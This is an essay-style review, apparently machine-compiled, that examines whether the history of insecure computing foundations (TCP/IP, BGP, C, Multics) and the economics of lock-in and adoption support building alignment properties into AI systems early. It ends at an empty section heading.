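# Insecure computing foundations as a precedent for AI alignment

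## The argument from insecure computing to AI alignment

Much of modern computing rests on designs that spread around the world without basic protections against misuse. The protocols that carry internet traffic had no way to check where a message came from. Email let a sender write any name in the "From" line. The programming language C, used to write the core of most operating systems, let a faulty program overwrite memory that held something else. Engineers have spent decades adding the missing protections, and the work is unfinished. Several AI researchers and one expert report for the state of California treat this history as a warning for AI. They argue that developers should now build in the features that make AI systems do what people intend, because those features will be slow and expensive to add once the world depends on the systems.

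A *protocol* is a shared set of rules for how systems format and exchange data. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) gives examples of insecure protocols. TCP/IP, the pair of protocols on which the internet has run since the 1980s, lacked *authentication*, a check that a message or its sender is what it claims to be. It had no way to verify the source address on a packet of data, so an attacker could pose as a trusted machine. HTTP, the protocol of the World Wide Web, had no *encryption* of its own, which would have scrambled data so that only the intended recipient could read it. Anybody on the path between a reader and a website could therefore eavesdrop on the page or alter it.

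A design is *insecure by design* if it lacks a protection because its specification never required one. A bug, by contrast, is a mistake in implementing the specification. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks on the internet use to tell each other where to send traffic, is insecure by design. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman et al., 2025) describes how it works. Each network announces the ranges of addresses it serves. Its neighbours add a step to the route and pass the announcement on, their neighbours do the same, and networks choose the shortest route to each destination. BGP does not check that a network holds the addresses it announces. An operator can therefore announce a very short route to someone else's addresses, by accident or on purpose, and receive or discard the traffic meant for them. This can happen when every router follows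 the protocol correctly, so there is no bug to fix.

A C program might reserve memory for a list of ten numbers but, because of a counting error, write an eleventh. The extra number overwrites whatever is next in memory, and an attacker who can choose that number may be able to take over the program. This overrun is a bug, and the programmer can fix it by correcting the line. But C does not check whether a write stays inside the list, so a similar error in another program can do the same damage. C lacks, by design, a property called *memory safety*, which guarantees that a program cannot read or write memory outside the objects it may use. Williams-King and colleagues see only two long-term remedies, which are to verify the code mathematically or to write it in a language that guarantees memory safety, such as Rust or Go.

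Fixing a bug leaves everything around it in place, but adding a missing property usually requires changing a *foundation*, which is any protocol, language, architecture or training method that much else depends on. Engineers can *retrofit* the property, adding it while the foundation stays in use, as they did when they put encryption underneath HTTP. The alternative is *replacement*, which means discarding the foundation, or part of what people have built on it, for a design that has the property, as when engineers rewrite a C program in Rust.

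In AI, the foundation is a *paradigm*, a way of building AI systems. The present one begins with *pretraining*, in which a large neural network (usually a transformer) learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves. For example, developers may fine-tune the model on requests that break a safety rule, each paired with the response they want. An *alignment property* is a feature that helps the finished system do what its developers and users intend, such as reliably telling an authorised instruction apart from other text. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes alignment more ambitiously, as building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely. Nobody has specified human values as exactly as an engineer can specify what authentication requires.

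### How the argument reached AI

The argument that security is hard to add to an existing system predates the internet. In 1972 the US Air Force asked a panel of specialists what it would take for people with different security clearances to share a computer. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), found that the designers of commercial operating systems had assumed a benign environment, in which any violation would be an accident, and had built controls to contain errors. For a system designed without security, there was "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Anderson reasoned that an attacker needs only one unguarded path, so the defence must check every access to every program and file, and a designer who adds checks piecemeal cannot know which paths remain open. The panel called it futile to patch known faults for this purpose,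 though it left room for rewriting selected parts of an operating system. This reasoning does not depend on how many people use the system and would apply even to a single machine in a locked building.

Writers on AI alignment had taken up the theme by 2017, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, published two fictional dialogues between a security professional and a philanthropist. The first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, builds on an earlier talk about why alignment is hard. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a start-up that makes trading drones plans to think about security once it has a working prototype and a pilot market. The professional replies that robustness is not something you can "bolt onto software as an afterthought", because every component that an attacker can reach, and every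 component that those components touch, has to be robust. This is Anderson's point about completeness, applied to a novel system with no established security practice.

In their roadmap for machine-learning safety, Hendrycks and colleagues use the internet as an example of why researchers should not put off safety work. They write that the internet began as an academic tool, designed with neither safety nor security in mind, and that after decades of patches its defences are still incomplete and increasingly complex. They cite a defence study reporting that most of the decisions that determine a system's safety are made early in its development. They add, as a reason unrelated to adoption, that safety methods need time for their flaws to be found. Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, for example, passed peer review and went unchallenged for years before somebody found the flaw. However,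 they expect the safety methods of ordinary software to transfer poorly to machine learning, where learned weights replace explicit instructions.

A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) refined the claim about cost in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They argued that some safety features are more expensive to add near the end of development, while others are infeasible by then, so developers have to deploy without them. They hope that work done now will have "founder effects", a term from population biology for the lasting influence of a few early individuals on their descendants.

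In *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) quote Anderson in a discussion that ends with generative AI. They describe "penetrate-and-patch", in which a company ships its software, waits for a break-in and then repairs the hole. They argue that software maintained this way stays open to the next attack. They also show how a reasonable design can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. MS-DOS, the operating system of the early IBM personal computer, suited a machine with one user and no network, but it became unsafe when people connected their computers to the internet.

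Williams-King and colleagues apply the comparison to the training of a single model. Developers pretrain a model first and fine-tune it for safety afterwards, which they see as adding security late to an existing architecture, much as engineers have tried to secure BGP. They expect gaps, because a model can act on far more inputs than any set of fine-tuning examples can cover. Experiments can test whether fine-tuning behaves like a retrofit. Redesigning the internet would be very expensive, so the remaining option there is to add a secure layer on top, and they accept that AI might sometimes be made safe in the same way. In most of the cases they discuss, they would prefer a different kind of system, with safety guarantees in its architecture from the start.

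The argument then reached government. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for expert advice on AI, and the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used the internet as one of its three main historical cases. The internet's first protocols served a small, trusted community, and their conventions stayed in use after the network outgrew it. Even a worm that compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day in 1988 brought no structural reform, and once the internet had become commercial the flaws had "effectively become locked in". The report draws a lesson for law as well as engineering, since the opportunity to set rules for AI may close too. It also names two ways in which AI differs from the internet: developers can test a model in isolation, and they keep greater control over its deployment.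 In the same sentence it asserts that the principle of anticipating harm still applies equally. This is hasty, because both differences directly affect how hard AI will be to repair, and the comparison depends on that difficulty.

The newest versions of the argument concern AI agents, systems that act through software tools, machines and other agents. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) draws on the history of connected household devices, which manufacturers shipped with fixed passwords and firmware that nobody could update. Attackers hijacked millions of cameras and video recorders to form a network called Mirai. Bucknall and colleagues more cautiously compare internet protocols with the protocols that connect agents to tools. They argue that the conditions for a costly security deficit are present, but say they have not shown that one exists. They also note that, unlike internet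 protocols, the models behind agents are updated so often that their weaknesses change within months, though an update can also improve security.

"Early" has a different meaning in each of these works. For Hendrycks and colleagues it means early in the growth of a research field. For Williams-King and colleagues it means early in a model's development, for Bommasani and colleagues before a political opportunity passes, and for Bucknall and colleagues before adoption makes a protocol hard to change. A laboratory could follow one piece of advice and not another, for example by starting safety research years before it is needed but applying all of the results in post-training.

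### The argument in five premises

No single author sets out every step, but the published versions fit together as follows.

1. The designers of widely used computing foundations left out security properties that they could have included at lower cost at the start.
2. Wide adoption then made those designs hard to change.
3. Repair was slow, partial and costly.
4. Present AI systems leave out comparable alignment properties.
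5. AI shares the conditions that made the older designs hard to change and their repair slow.

Conclusion: developers should build alignment properties into AI systems early.

Premise 1 is a counterfactual claim, so high repair costs alone cannot establish it. It fails if the security property did not exist yet, or if the computers of the time lacked the resources to support it. It also fails if a secure design would have lost to an insecure rival, since the world would then have ended up with an insecure foundation anyway. This last possibility is serious because the extra time needed to build securely could give a competitor a large advantage. The security professional in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* says that building a novel system securely adds two years or 50% to development time, whichever is less, and calls this an optimistic minimum.

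The second premise is that wide adoption made insecure designs hard to fix. As more people use a protocol, it becomes more useful to each of them (a *network effect*), and more deployed systems come to depend on it (its *installed base*). Switching may become so hard that the design stays in use even though a better one exists, which is *lock-in*. Size seems to matter, since ARPANET, the small research network from which the internet grew, switched off its old protocol on 1 January 1983 and ran on TCP/IP from then on. A comparable switch on a network with a vast installed base would count against the premise. So would evidence that the difficulty had another cause. If Anderson's completeness problem explains most of it, an operating system with ten users would have been nearly as hard to secure as one with ten million.

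Successful repairs are evidence against premise 3. One success would not overturn it, but a series of retrofits that reached most users, worked, and cost little compared with the harm they prevented would. The premise could also be misleading because a repair can be slow when hardly anybody wants it for many years, even if it isn't difficult. Twenty years of that kind of delay would be weak evidence of how fast engineers could work in an emergency.

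Premise 4 depends almost entirely on the word "comparable". Tests showing that current models already have the properties in question, reliably and under attack, would refute it. The premise could also fail because the properties differ in kind. Bucknall and colleagues observe that the technical pieces for encrypting the web were in place by the late 1990s but adoption lagged, whereas many problems in agent security have no robust technical solution yet. Developers haven't left out a feature if nobody knows how to make it. If alignment as a whole also lacks robust solutions, the history of the internet supports doing more research but offers much less guidance on what to put into the next model.

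The last premise would be false if AI turned out to be easy to change once in use. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has taken roughly this view. The essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes him as saying that only rather incompetent designers would lack "a mechanism by which new terms in the objective could be added" to stop bad behaviour they had not foreseen. If a developer can correct a model centrally and give every user the corrected version within days, the history of BGP has little relevance. But replacing a model with its successor leaves the paradigm in place. To refute the premise, a critic would have to show either that replacing models is enough to supply the missing properties, or that the paradigm itself is easy to leave, along with the hardware, tools and skills built around it. The critic would also have to show that bad behaviour is noticed in time and that nothing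 prevents the correction.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if developers now know enough to build in the right thing. Lock-in preserves bad designs as well as good ones, so a mistaken alignment method that everybody adopted early would be as hard to remove as a missing one is to add.

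## Whether security could have been built in at the start

Premise 1, that designers could have included the missing protections more easily at the start, holds for only some protections. With little extra computing time, an engineer writing the TCP specification around 1980 could have made connections much harder to forge. They could not have secured the routing of traffic, because nobody had a workable design for that even in 2004. It is harder to tell whether people would have adopted more secure designs over less secure ones.

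### Why the designers left security out

The usual explanation for the lack of early security is that the first users trusted each other. Bucknall and colleagues point out that in the 1970s personal computers were rare and access from home seemed implausible. They also say that the academics who used the network thought security undesirable, and quote the view that scholars should not have to build "walls as high as the sky" to protect their privacy. But that quotation comes from a Cornell University commission's report on the 1988 worm, so it is better evidence of how academics defended an open network after an attack than of what the designers were thinking a decade earlier.

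David Clark, the internet's chief protocol architect for most of the 1980s, set out the designers' priorities in a 1988 paper, *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*. (DARPA is the US defence research agency that funded the work.) The main aim was to connect existing networks. Clark ranked seven further goals below it. The first was to keep communication going when networks or the gateways between them failed. The next five were to support several types of service, accommodate many kinds of network, let different organisations manage their own parts, be cost-effective and make it easy to attach a new computer. The last was to account for who used which resources.

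Clark's list of the Internet's design goals does not include security. The designers put survival first because they expected a hostile environment, but they planned for an enemy who would destroy equipment, not one who would join the network and send false messages. Clark wrote that a different order of goals would have produced a different architecture, and that the designers of a commercial network would have put accountability near the top.

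Specialists already knew that shared computers needed protection. Anderson's panel had told the Air Force so in 1972. Bommasani and colleagues also cite a 1976 survey article that reported 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000. They present it as part of a growing academic call for internet security, but the article was about the structure of operating systems, so it is weak evidence that anybody knew how to protect a network.

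Engineers also lacked a practical way to encrypt traffic between strangers. Two machines that use a conventional cipher must first share a secret key, and on a large network every pair needs a separate key. Public-key cryptography removes most of this problem, because each machine can publish one key and keep a matching one secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, about three years after Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn began designing TCP, and the first practical scheme soon followed. ARPANET did not switch to TCP/IP until 1983, so the designers had several years to add the new method, though it was immature and required a lot of computing power for the time.

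Cerf has given more than one reason why the internet's designers did not build in security at the start. Sjouwerman (2019), in *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, quotes a Business Insider interview in which Cerf said that after five years on the project he wanted to "get it built and tested" and did not want to stop to integrate public-key cryptography. In a 2014 online discussion, he had said that he worked on a secured version of the internet with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the US government, but that it used classified technology he could not share with his colleagues.

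Sjouwerman, who ran a security-training company, suspects that the 2019 account leaves something out. He quotes a summary of a *Washington Post* article, according to which Cerf and Kahn did try to build encryption into TCP/IP but met resistance from the NSA. He dates this to 1978. The Internet Hall of Fame's *The Making of a Vulnerable Internet* (2015) names four pioneers whom the newspaper interviewed: Clark, Cerf, Leonard Kleinrock and Steve Crocker. The story is best read as participants' testimony from almost forty years after the event. All of these accounts may be true, but they have different consequences for premise 1. If Cerf was merely in a hurry, he could have included encryption by accepting a delay. If the NSA prevented it, he may never have had that option, however easy the engineering was.

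### Bellovin's critique of TCP/IP

*A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"* reprints a critique that Steven Bellovin published in April 1989, a few months after the worm, and adds his comments from about fifteen years later on what he had got right and wrong. He had worked at Bell Labs, where colleagues often broke the internal network by misconfiguring a machine, and he reasoned that an attacker could do deliberately whatever his colleagues did by accident. He looked for weaknesses in the protocols themselves and set aside ordinary bugs, because they "come and go".

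His first example was an attack discovered by Robert Morris, who later wrote the 1988 worm. To open a TCP connection, a client sends a server a starting number, the server replies with its own, and the client has to acknowledge it. An attacker who puts a trusted machine's address on a packet doesn't see the reply, which goes to the trusted machine, and so has to guess the server's number. But the version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley, raised its starting number by a fixed amount every second, and by half that amount for every new connection. The attacker could open an ordinary connection, note the number, work out the next one and acknowledge it. The attacker could then run commands on the server, because Berkeley's remote-access tools accepted them from any trusted address.

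The weakness was in the official TCP specification as well as in Berkeley's code. The specification called for a much faster counter, which advanced 250,000 times a second, but Bellovin calculated that this would only delay an attacker. The attacker would have to predict how long a packet would take to reach the server and return. A prediction good to within 10 milliseconds would leave 2,500 possible counter values, and each attempt would take about five seconds. If the attempts are treated as independent guesses, the attacker would have a 45 per cent chance of success after 7,500 seconds and a 99.9 per cent chance after a day.

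Bellovin proposed encrypting the counter with the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government published in 1977, so that an outsider could not predict the next value. This took little computation, since a server needed only one encryption per connection, and each took 2.3 milliseconds on a processor that executed a million instructions a second. It would have stopped an attacker who was guessing the value, though not one who could read the traffic. The designers of TCP could have specified it at the start, so premise 1 looks right for this protection.

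Encrypting all traffic took far more computation. The cipher works on blocks of eight bytes. At 2.3 milliseconds a block, the same processor could encrypt about 3.5 kilobytes a second, or a page or two of text. A standard Ethernet cable could carry over 300 times as much. Special hardware could help, but in 1989 Bellovin described encryption devices as expensive, often slow, hard to administer and uncommon among civilians.

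Premise 1 fails for routing, which had no easy remedy. A router can check that an announcement came from its neighbour, but a more distant router may have deceived the neighbour. To verify the whole chain, routers would have needed digital signatures that took little computation to produce and check, and these were not available in 1989. By the time of the retrospective, researchers had proposed several schemes, but each had drawbacks and nobody had deployed one. Bellovin still called the defence of routing a research problem.

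Stephen Kent, a network-security specialist, criticized Bellovin's 1989 paper, replying that TCP had never guaranteed unpredictable sequence numbers. Berkeley's programmers had built tools that depended on them, and no official standard had approved trusting a machine by its address. Bellovin later accepted this. The criticism makes it harder to blame TCP's designers, who would have had to foresee that other people would use their protocol for a purpose they had not intended.

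The best advice of 1989 also contained mistakes. Bellovin recommended authentication along the lines of the 1978 Needham-Schroeder protocol. In 1996 a researcher found a flaw in a version of that protocol only three lines long. Bellovin also praised Hesiod, a system from MIT, as a way to prevent forged answers from the domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Hesiod protected answers in transit but not the underlying data, so a name server that had been deceived could still send a false answer that passed authentication. If either design had been built into the internet's foundation in 1989, engineers might have spent the following decades trying to remove it.

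Some networks with a single owner did have strong protection. The US Defense Data Network encrypted the main lines between its switching computers. For traffic that needed more protection, the military had the Blacker Front End, a device that sat between a computer and the network. Before the computer could contact a new destination, the device had to get permission from one central server and encryption keys from another. TCP/IP could therefore carry secure traffic in the 1980s if one authority decided who could communicate and handed out the keys. The civilian internet had no such authority. Blacker was also a retrofit, since the protocols on the computer behind it did not have to change.

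Cerf has defended the decision to leave security out. In the interview that Sjouwerman quotes, he was not certain he would do things differently if he could start again, and said that security "is retrofittable into the internet". Bellovin's retrospective partly supports him. By the time Bellovin wrote it, engineers had developed cryptographic protocols for remote login, email and web browsing, and the internet's main standards body refused to approve new protocols whose only compulsory form of authentication was an unencrypted password. Routing remained the major exception. Most people who collected their email from a server also still sent a simple password without encryption, although an encrypted version existed.

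Bellovin also attributed most of the internet's security problems at that time to buggy code. Attackers may have exploited bugs because that was the easiest way in, and might have attacked the protocols if the code had been better. But a perfectly secure TCP/IP would not have prevented most of the problems he saw.

### Whether a more secure design would have won

Multics, an operating system that MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began developing in the mid-1960s, had security among its original goals. Paul Karger and Roger Schell attacked it for the US Air Force in the early 1970s and reviewed the results in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). They found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems, though these errors, in which data overruns the space reserved for it, are common in C programs. PL/I, the main programming language of Multics, required programmers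 to declare the length of a piece of text, and the Multics hardware could prevent data from being run as a program. Such protection was therefore possible on the machines of the time, which supports premise 1.

The original attention to security in Multics was not sufficient, since Karger and Schell still broke in. They concluded in 1974 that before Multics faced skilled attackers in an open environment, it needed to be restructured around a small core whose correctness could be verified. They also found that the early attention to security had made later improvements much easier.

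Multics nevertheless lost to Unix. Bell Labs left the project in 1969, and two of its programmers, Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, then wrote a much smaller system for a cheap minicomputer. Multics ran at fewer than a hundred sites, the last of which shut it down in 2000. Security was not necessarily what held it back, because Multics also needed specialised, expensive hardware, while Unix was easy to move to other machines and AT&T licensed it to universities for a small fee.

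The contest between TCP/IP and its main rival is not a clean test either. In the 1980s international standards bodies developed a family of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). As Bucknall and colleagues recount, it had the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations, and manufacturers including IBM and DEC. The OSI committees tried to finish their specifications before anyone implemented them, and they had to reconcile so many interests that the protocols became extremely complex. Companies struggled to build versions that worked together. The internet's engineers asked for working code with each proposal and revised their specifications as they used them. By the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP.

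Security was a later addition to OSI too. Its basic model dates from 1984, and the standard for its security architecture from 1989. OSI is therefore better evidence of the risk of delay than of a careful design losing to a careless one. A complete design that arrives late can lose to a partial one that people already use, and security work would have slowed either project. One offshoot of OSI, the X.509 format for digital certificates, survived and still underpins internet security.

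The Exterior Gateway Protocol (EGP), which networks used to exchange routes before BGP, is a less famous case that fits the objection better. EGP assumed a single core network with all the others attached to it. The core requested routes from each outside gateway, and the gateway had to include a number from the request in its reply, which made false replies hard to insert. Bellovin judged EGP reasonably secure because it allowed only limited arrangements of networks. The same limits kept it from serving an internet with many interconnected large networks, so they had to be abandoned for the internet to grow. BGP could serve such an internet, but it was easier to attack because it carried more complex information.

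Richard Gabriel, a Lisp programmer, tried to explain why Unix and C had spread faster than the Lisp systems he admired in *The Rise of Worse is Better*, part of an essay he wrote around 1990. He contrasted two styles of design. In the style he associated with MIT, a system must be correct and consistent even if that makes it complicated to build. In the other, which he called "worse is better", the builder keeps the implementation simple even if that means sacrificing some correctness or completeness.

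Gabriel's example was an interruption that arrives while the operating system is carrying out a program's request. In the MIT solution, the system backed out and resumed the request automatically, which required difficult code. Unix returned an error and left the program to try again. A simple system like this runs on modest machines and is easy to copy to new ones, so it spreads first. Its users then improve it, but by then they have learned to accept its faults. Gabriel was writing about software quality in general, not security, and he later rebutted his own essay under a pseudonym.

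Applied to security, his argument becomes a selection objection to premise 1. Our foundations may be insecure because the designs that left security out were the ones that spread. If so, even if Cerf had been more careful, he would have produced a more secure protocol that few people used. The objection is strong for protections that burden everybody who adopts them, such as special hardware or a central authority for keys. It is much weaker for the encrypted TCP counter, because users would never have noticed it and so no rival could have won many customers by leaving it out.

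Where the objection holds, telling one developer to build in security early will not help much, because a competitor can skip the work and reach users first. A rule that binds every competitor would remove that advantage. So would protection that is easier to add, and Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend research to reduce how much capability an AI developer must give up for a safety feature.

### What the figures measure

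Several numbers make the case for early action look more exact than it is. Hendrycks and Mazeika report that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. They describe their source as a report that combines findings from multiple technologies, but the source, *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition* by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller (1984), is about the purchase of aircraft. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of design decisions while they develop the concept, define the requirements and settle the architecture.

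These percentages describe when people make decisions, not how much it costs to reverse them, and we should expect most design decisions to be made by the end of the design stage. The percentages also come from fields in which the buyer usually knows what the system is for, whereas the designers of TCP didn't know that banks and hospitals would depend on it.

The figure for total losses has more serious problems. Bommasani and colleagues write that the failure to secure the internet costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", and then that consumers lose 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP a year, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. They cite the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published the underlying study, *Cybercrime Losses* (Thomas 2020). But *Cybercrime Losses* estimated business losses in 2016 and did not cover crimes against individuals.

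Thomas took a 2005 government survey of 36,000 businesses, of which 8,079 replied, and scaled up the results to the 2016 economy. He got a lower bound of $167.9 billion by assuming that the businesses that did not reply had lost nothing, and an upper bound of $770 billion by assuming that the average American company had lost as much as the average respondent. He also ran a simulation that varied the inputs, and 90 per cent of the results fell below $473 billion, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. He suspected that these totals were too low, because the digital economy had more than doubled since the survey.

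A better survey would narrow this range but still not show how much the internet's missing protections cost. Thomas counted any crime committed using a computer, including embezzlement, fraud and sabotage by viruses. An employee can embezzle through the company's accounting software without exploiting a flaw in TCP/IP, and many of the other crimes probably exploited bugs or stolen passwords. Insecure protocols therefore account for an unknown fraction of his estimate, and earlier action could have prevented only part of that fraction.

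Software engineers also often cite Barry Boehm's finding that, in large projects, an error in the requirements could cost about 100 times as much to correct after delivery as at the beginning. His *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) compared the cost of correcting errors at successive stages of a project, using data from companies such as IBM and TRW. The cost increase was much smaller in small projects, and in 2001 Boehm and Victor Basili put it at about five to one for small, non-critical systems.

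Tim Menzies and colleagues found no such increase when they studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 for *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016). Developers on these projects had logged the time they spent on each problem. The problems they resolved in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than those they resolved soon after introducing them. The teams all followed a disciplined development process, so less orderly projects might show a different pattern. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat Boehm's ratio as a law.

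Neither result is strong evidence about the internet. Boehm and Menzies studied error correction within a project, where the people responsible for the software can decide to change it. Nobody has that power over TCP/IP or BGP, because an engineer who knows how to fix a protocol must still persuade the owners of other machines to install the fix.

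## How widespread adoption makes a design hard to change

According to premise 2, persuading people to install a more secure protocol becomes much harder once the old one is widely used. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly with products such as typewriters and video recorders, and on the whole their work supports the premise. But the number of users matters less than whether each gains by switching before the others, and whether anybody can make them all switch.

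Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, separate two reasons why people stay with a product. The first is *switching costs*, which buyers face if they buy the same kind of product repeatedly and would find it costly to change supplier. An accountant who spent years learning one company's software faces these costs even if nobody else uses it. The second is network effects, which come from other people's use of the product. They can be direct, as when a telephone becomes more useful because more friends have one, or indirect, as when the spread of video recorders leads more shops to rent films. A large installed base therefore attracts new users and grows further. Farrell and Klemperer call the result "collective switching costs". Each user could afford the new product, but would lose contact with everybody who kept the old one.

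In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur used a table of payoffs to show how a group can end up with the wrong technology. Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce his example in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, though they dispute his conclusion. The first person to choose gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. Both payoffs rise as more people adopt, but B's rises faster. If everybody's payoff depends on the final number of users, B is better for any group larger than thirty. The first person still picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second person, and so on. Paul David had told a similar story about typewriters in 1985. Typists did not learn the Dvorak keyboard, which he considered much faster than QWERTY, because few machines had it, and few machines had it because typists had not learned it.

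### Why nobody moves first

A simple model makes the problem easier to see. Suppose that many companies use an insecure protocol, and each will adopt a secure version when

a + b·s > c

Here *a* is what a company gains by adopting alone, *s* is the share of companies that have already adopted, *b* is the weight given to that share, and *c* is the cost.

Suppose b = 10, c = 3 and a = 0. The first company to adopt would pay 3 and gain nothing, so it waits, and so does every other company. Adopting is worthwhile only when s is above 30 per cent, even though each company would gain 10 at a cost of 3 if they all adopted. Now let a = 1, perhaps because the secure version also makes the company's own network easier to manage. The condition becomes 1 + 10s > 3, so the threshold falls to 20 per cent. This small private benefit reduces the number of companies that somebody has to recruit by a third,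 but adoption still does not start on its own, because the first company would pay 3 to gain 1.

Real companies differ in how much they gain from adopting, which can help adoption spread. Imagine that 10 companies in 100 would each gain 3.5 by adopting alone, another 15 would gain 2.5, and the other 75 would gain 1. The first 10 adopt at once. Their adoption is worth 1 to every other company, which is enough to bring in the next 15, and once those 25 have adopted, the rest follow. But if the middle group gained only 1.5 by adopting alone, adoption would stop at 10 per cent. *Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (Goldberg, 2012) traces such threshold models back to work by Mark Granovetter in 1978. In the version it describes, people adopt once a certain number of their friends have, and the problem is to find the smallest group whose adoption could lead everybody else to adopt.

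The model assumes that companies react to what others have already done. If they could predict each other's choices, they might all switch together. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) describes a model by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner in which identical companies that know each other's preferences always switch to a better standard, however widespread the old one is. Companies get stuck on the old standard when they are unsure what the others want. A gradual change makes waiting more tempting, because the first companies to switch bear most of the temporary cost of being incompatible. Economists call it *excess inertia* when users keep an old technology even though they would be better off if they all switched.

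Chan, Dash and colleagues simulated this process for internet routing in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (2006). In their model, a network adopted a secure protocol if the immediate benefit exceeded a cost that was the same for every network. They measured the benefit as how much adopting reduced the probability that a single malicious network elsewhere could divert the traffic passing through the adopter. They chose some initial adopters, worked out which other networks would then join, and repeated the calculation until no more did.

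The outcome was almost all or nothing. In one simulation, the 25 best-connected networks started with S-BGP, a scheme in which each network signs its step of a route. Nearly all networks adopted it if the cost was less than the value of a 2.3-percentage-point gain in the probability of safe delivery. Above that cost, adoption stalled at a low level. In the first round of decisions, adoption declined smoothly as the cost rose, so the sharp threshold came from later rounds, in which each new adopter made adoption more attractive to the rest.

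Which networks adopted first also mattered. The 25 best-connected networks carried so much traffic that they could start a cascade at adoption costs too high for American universities or government bodies to start one, even when those groups contained ten times as many networks. The share *s* in the simple model does not capture this difference.

Whether a weaker and cheaper protection spread more easily depended on the attacker. If the attacker could read routing messages anywhere on the internet, a scheme that authenticated only the origin of a route and its first step did almost as well as full protection. Few networks had secure neighbours in the early rounds, so the attacker could usually get around either scheme. Chan and colleagues thought it more realistic that an attacker would see only the messages sent to its own network. In that case, S-BGP could spread at about ten times the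 highest cost at which weaker schemes could.

Chan and colleagues warn that their thresholds do not correspond to sums of money and cannot predict whether networks will adopt a protocol. The cliff is probably also so sharp partly because the model assumes that every network faces the same cost. With unequal costs, adoption could stall halfway, as in the example of the 100 companies, or proceed slowly, as it has for BGP protection.

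### How to start adoption

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get past the threshold. An authority can order everybody to adopt the protection, or order just enough parties that the rest are persuaded to follow. Designers can bundle the protection with something users want immediately, or make it useful within a single organisation. Companies can agree to adopt it together, and a government or industry group can pay part of the cost. In the model, bundling raises *a* and a subsidy lowers *c*, while a partial order or an agreement raises *s*.

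SSH, a program for controlling a distant computer over an encrypted connection, succeeded because it was useful within a single organisation. In *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, Rosasco and Larochelle call it a rare case of a more secure technology largely replacing an entrenched one, a program called telnet. They found that network effects had not been a significant obstacle, because people mostly used SSH to reach their own organisation's computers, so an organisation got nearly all the benefit by switching alone. The SSH command also worked much like the ones it replaced.

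In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore explain the spread of IPsec in the same way. (This is Ross Anderson of Cambridge University, not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force report.) IPsec encrypts internet traffic, and companies could install it one at a time to protect their internal links. But Ozment and Schechter point out that this use gave outsiders no reason to adopt it, so IPsec did not spread much further.

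Authentication has an additional problem. Suppose Bob checks signatures and receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. If he doesn't know whether Alice signs her messages, he can't tell whether this one is a forgery. If he accepts unsigned messages, he gains little from checking signatures, and if he rejects them, he cuts himself off from everybody who has not adopted. He therefore loses the most by insisting on signatures at the beginning. Suppose he loses an extra 5 by rejecting unsigned messages when nobody else has adopted, and this loss falls linearly to zero as everyone adopts. With a = 0, the condition becomes 10s > 3 + 5(1 − s), and the threshold rises from 30 to 53 per cent.

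Ozment and Schechter hoped to solve this with DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the domain name system so that a domain can publish a trustworthy statement that it always authenticates itself. DNSSEC needed adopters too, but the US government was planning to require it in some agencies and was funding free software. Ozment and Schechter expected these measures and bundling to lead to widespread adoption among those who would benefit, but did not know how quickly. Twenty years later, Bucknall and colleagues report that adoption is still in single digits. The six methods are a useful list of what can help, but the model has no real numbers for *a*, *b* and *c*, so Ozment and Schechter could not use it to calculate how much help DNSSEC needed.

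Sometimes the people who must adopt a new design gain nothing from it, however many others adopt it. Clayton (2013), in *Overview of Economic Models*, describes SHIM6, a method for keeping a company's connections alive when one of its internet providers fails. It works only if the computers at the other end also use it, and their owners have no reason to install it. The company can instead tell the whole internet about an extra route to its network. Clayton estimated that each such route cost the world's network operators about $77,000 in equipment, while the company paid a few thousand euros.

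Clayton considered it "lazy" to blame the installed base for such failures. TCP/IP had acquired many new features since 1990, and email had changed too, usually where early adopters benefited. But he also cited tests in which firewalls and similar devices removed the request for a new TCP feature 14 per cent of the time. Even when the computers at both ends of a connection support a feature, equipment that belongs to somebody else can block it.

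### Coordination and replacement

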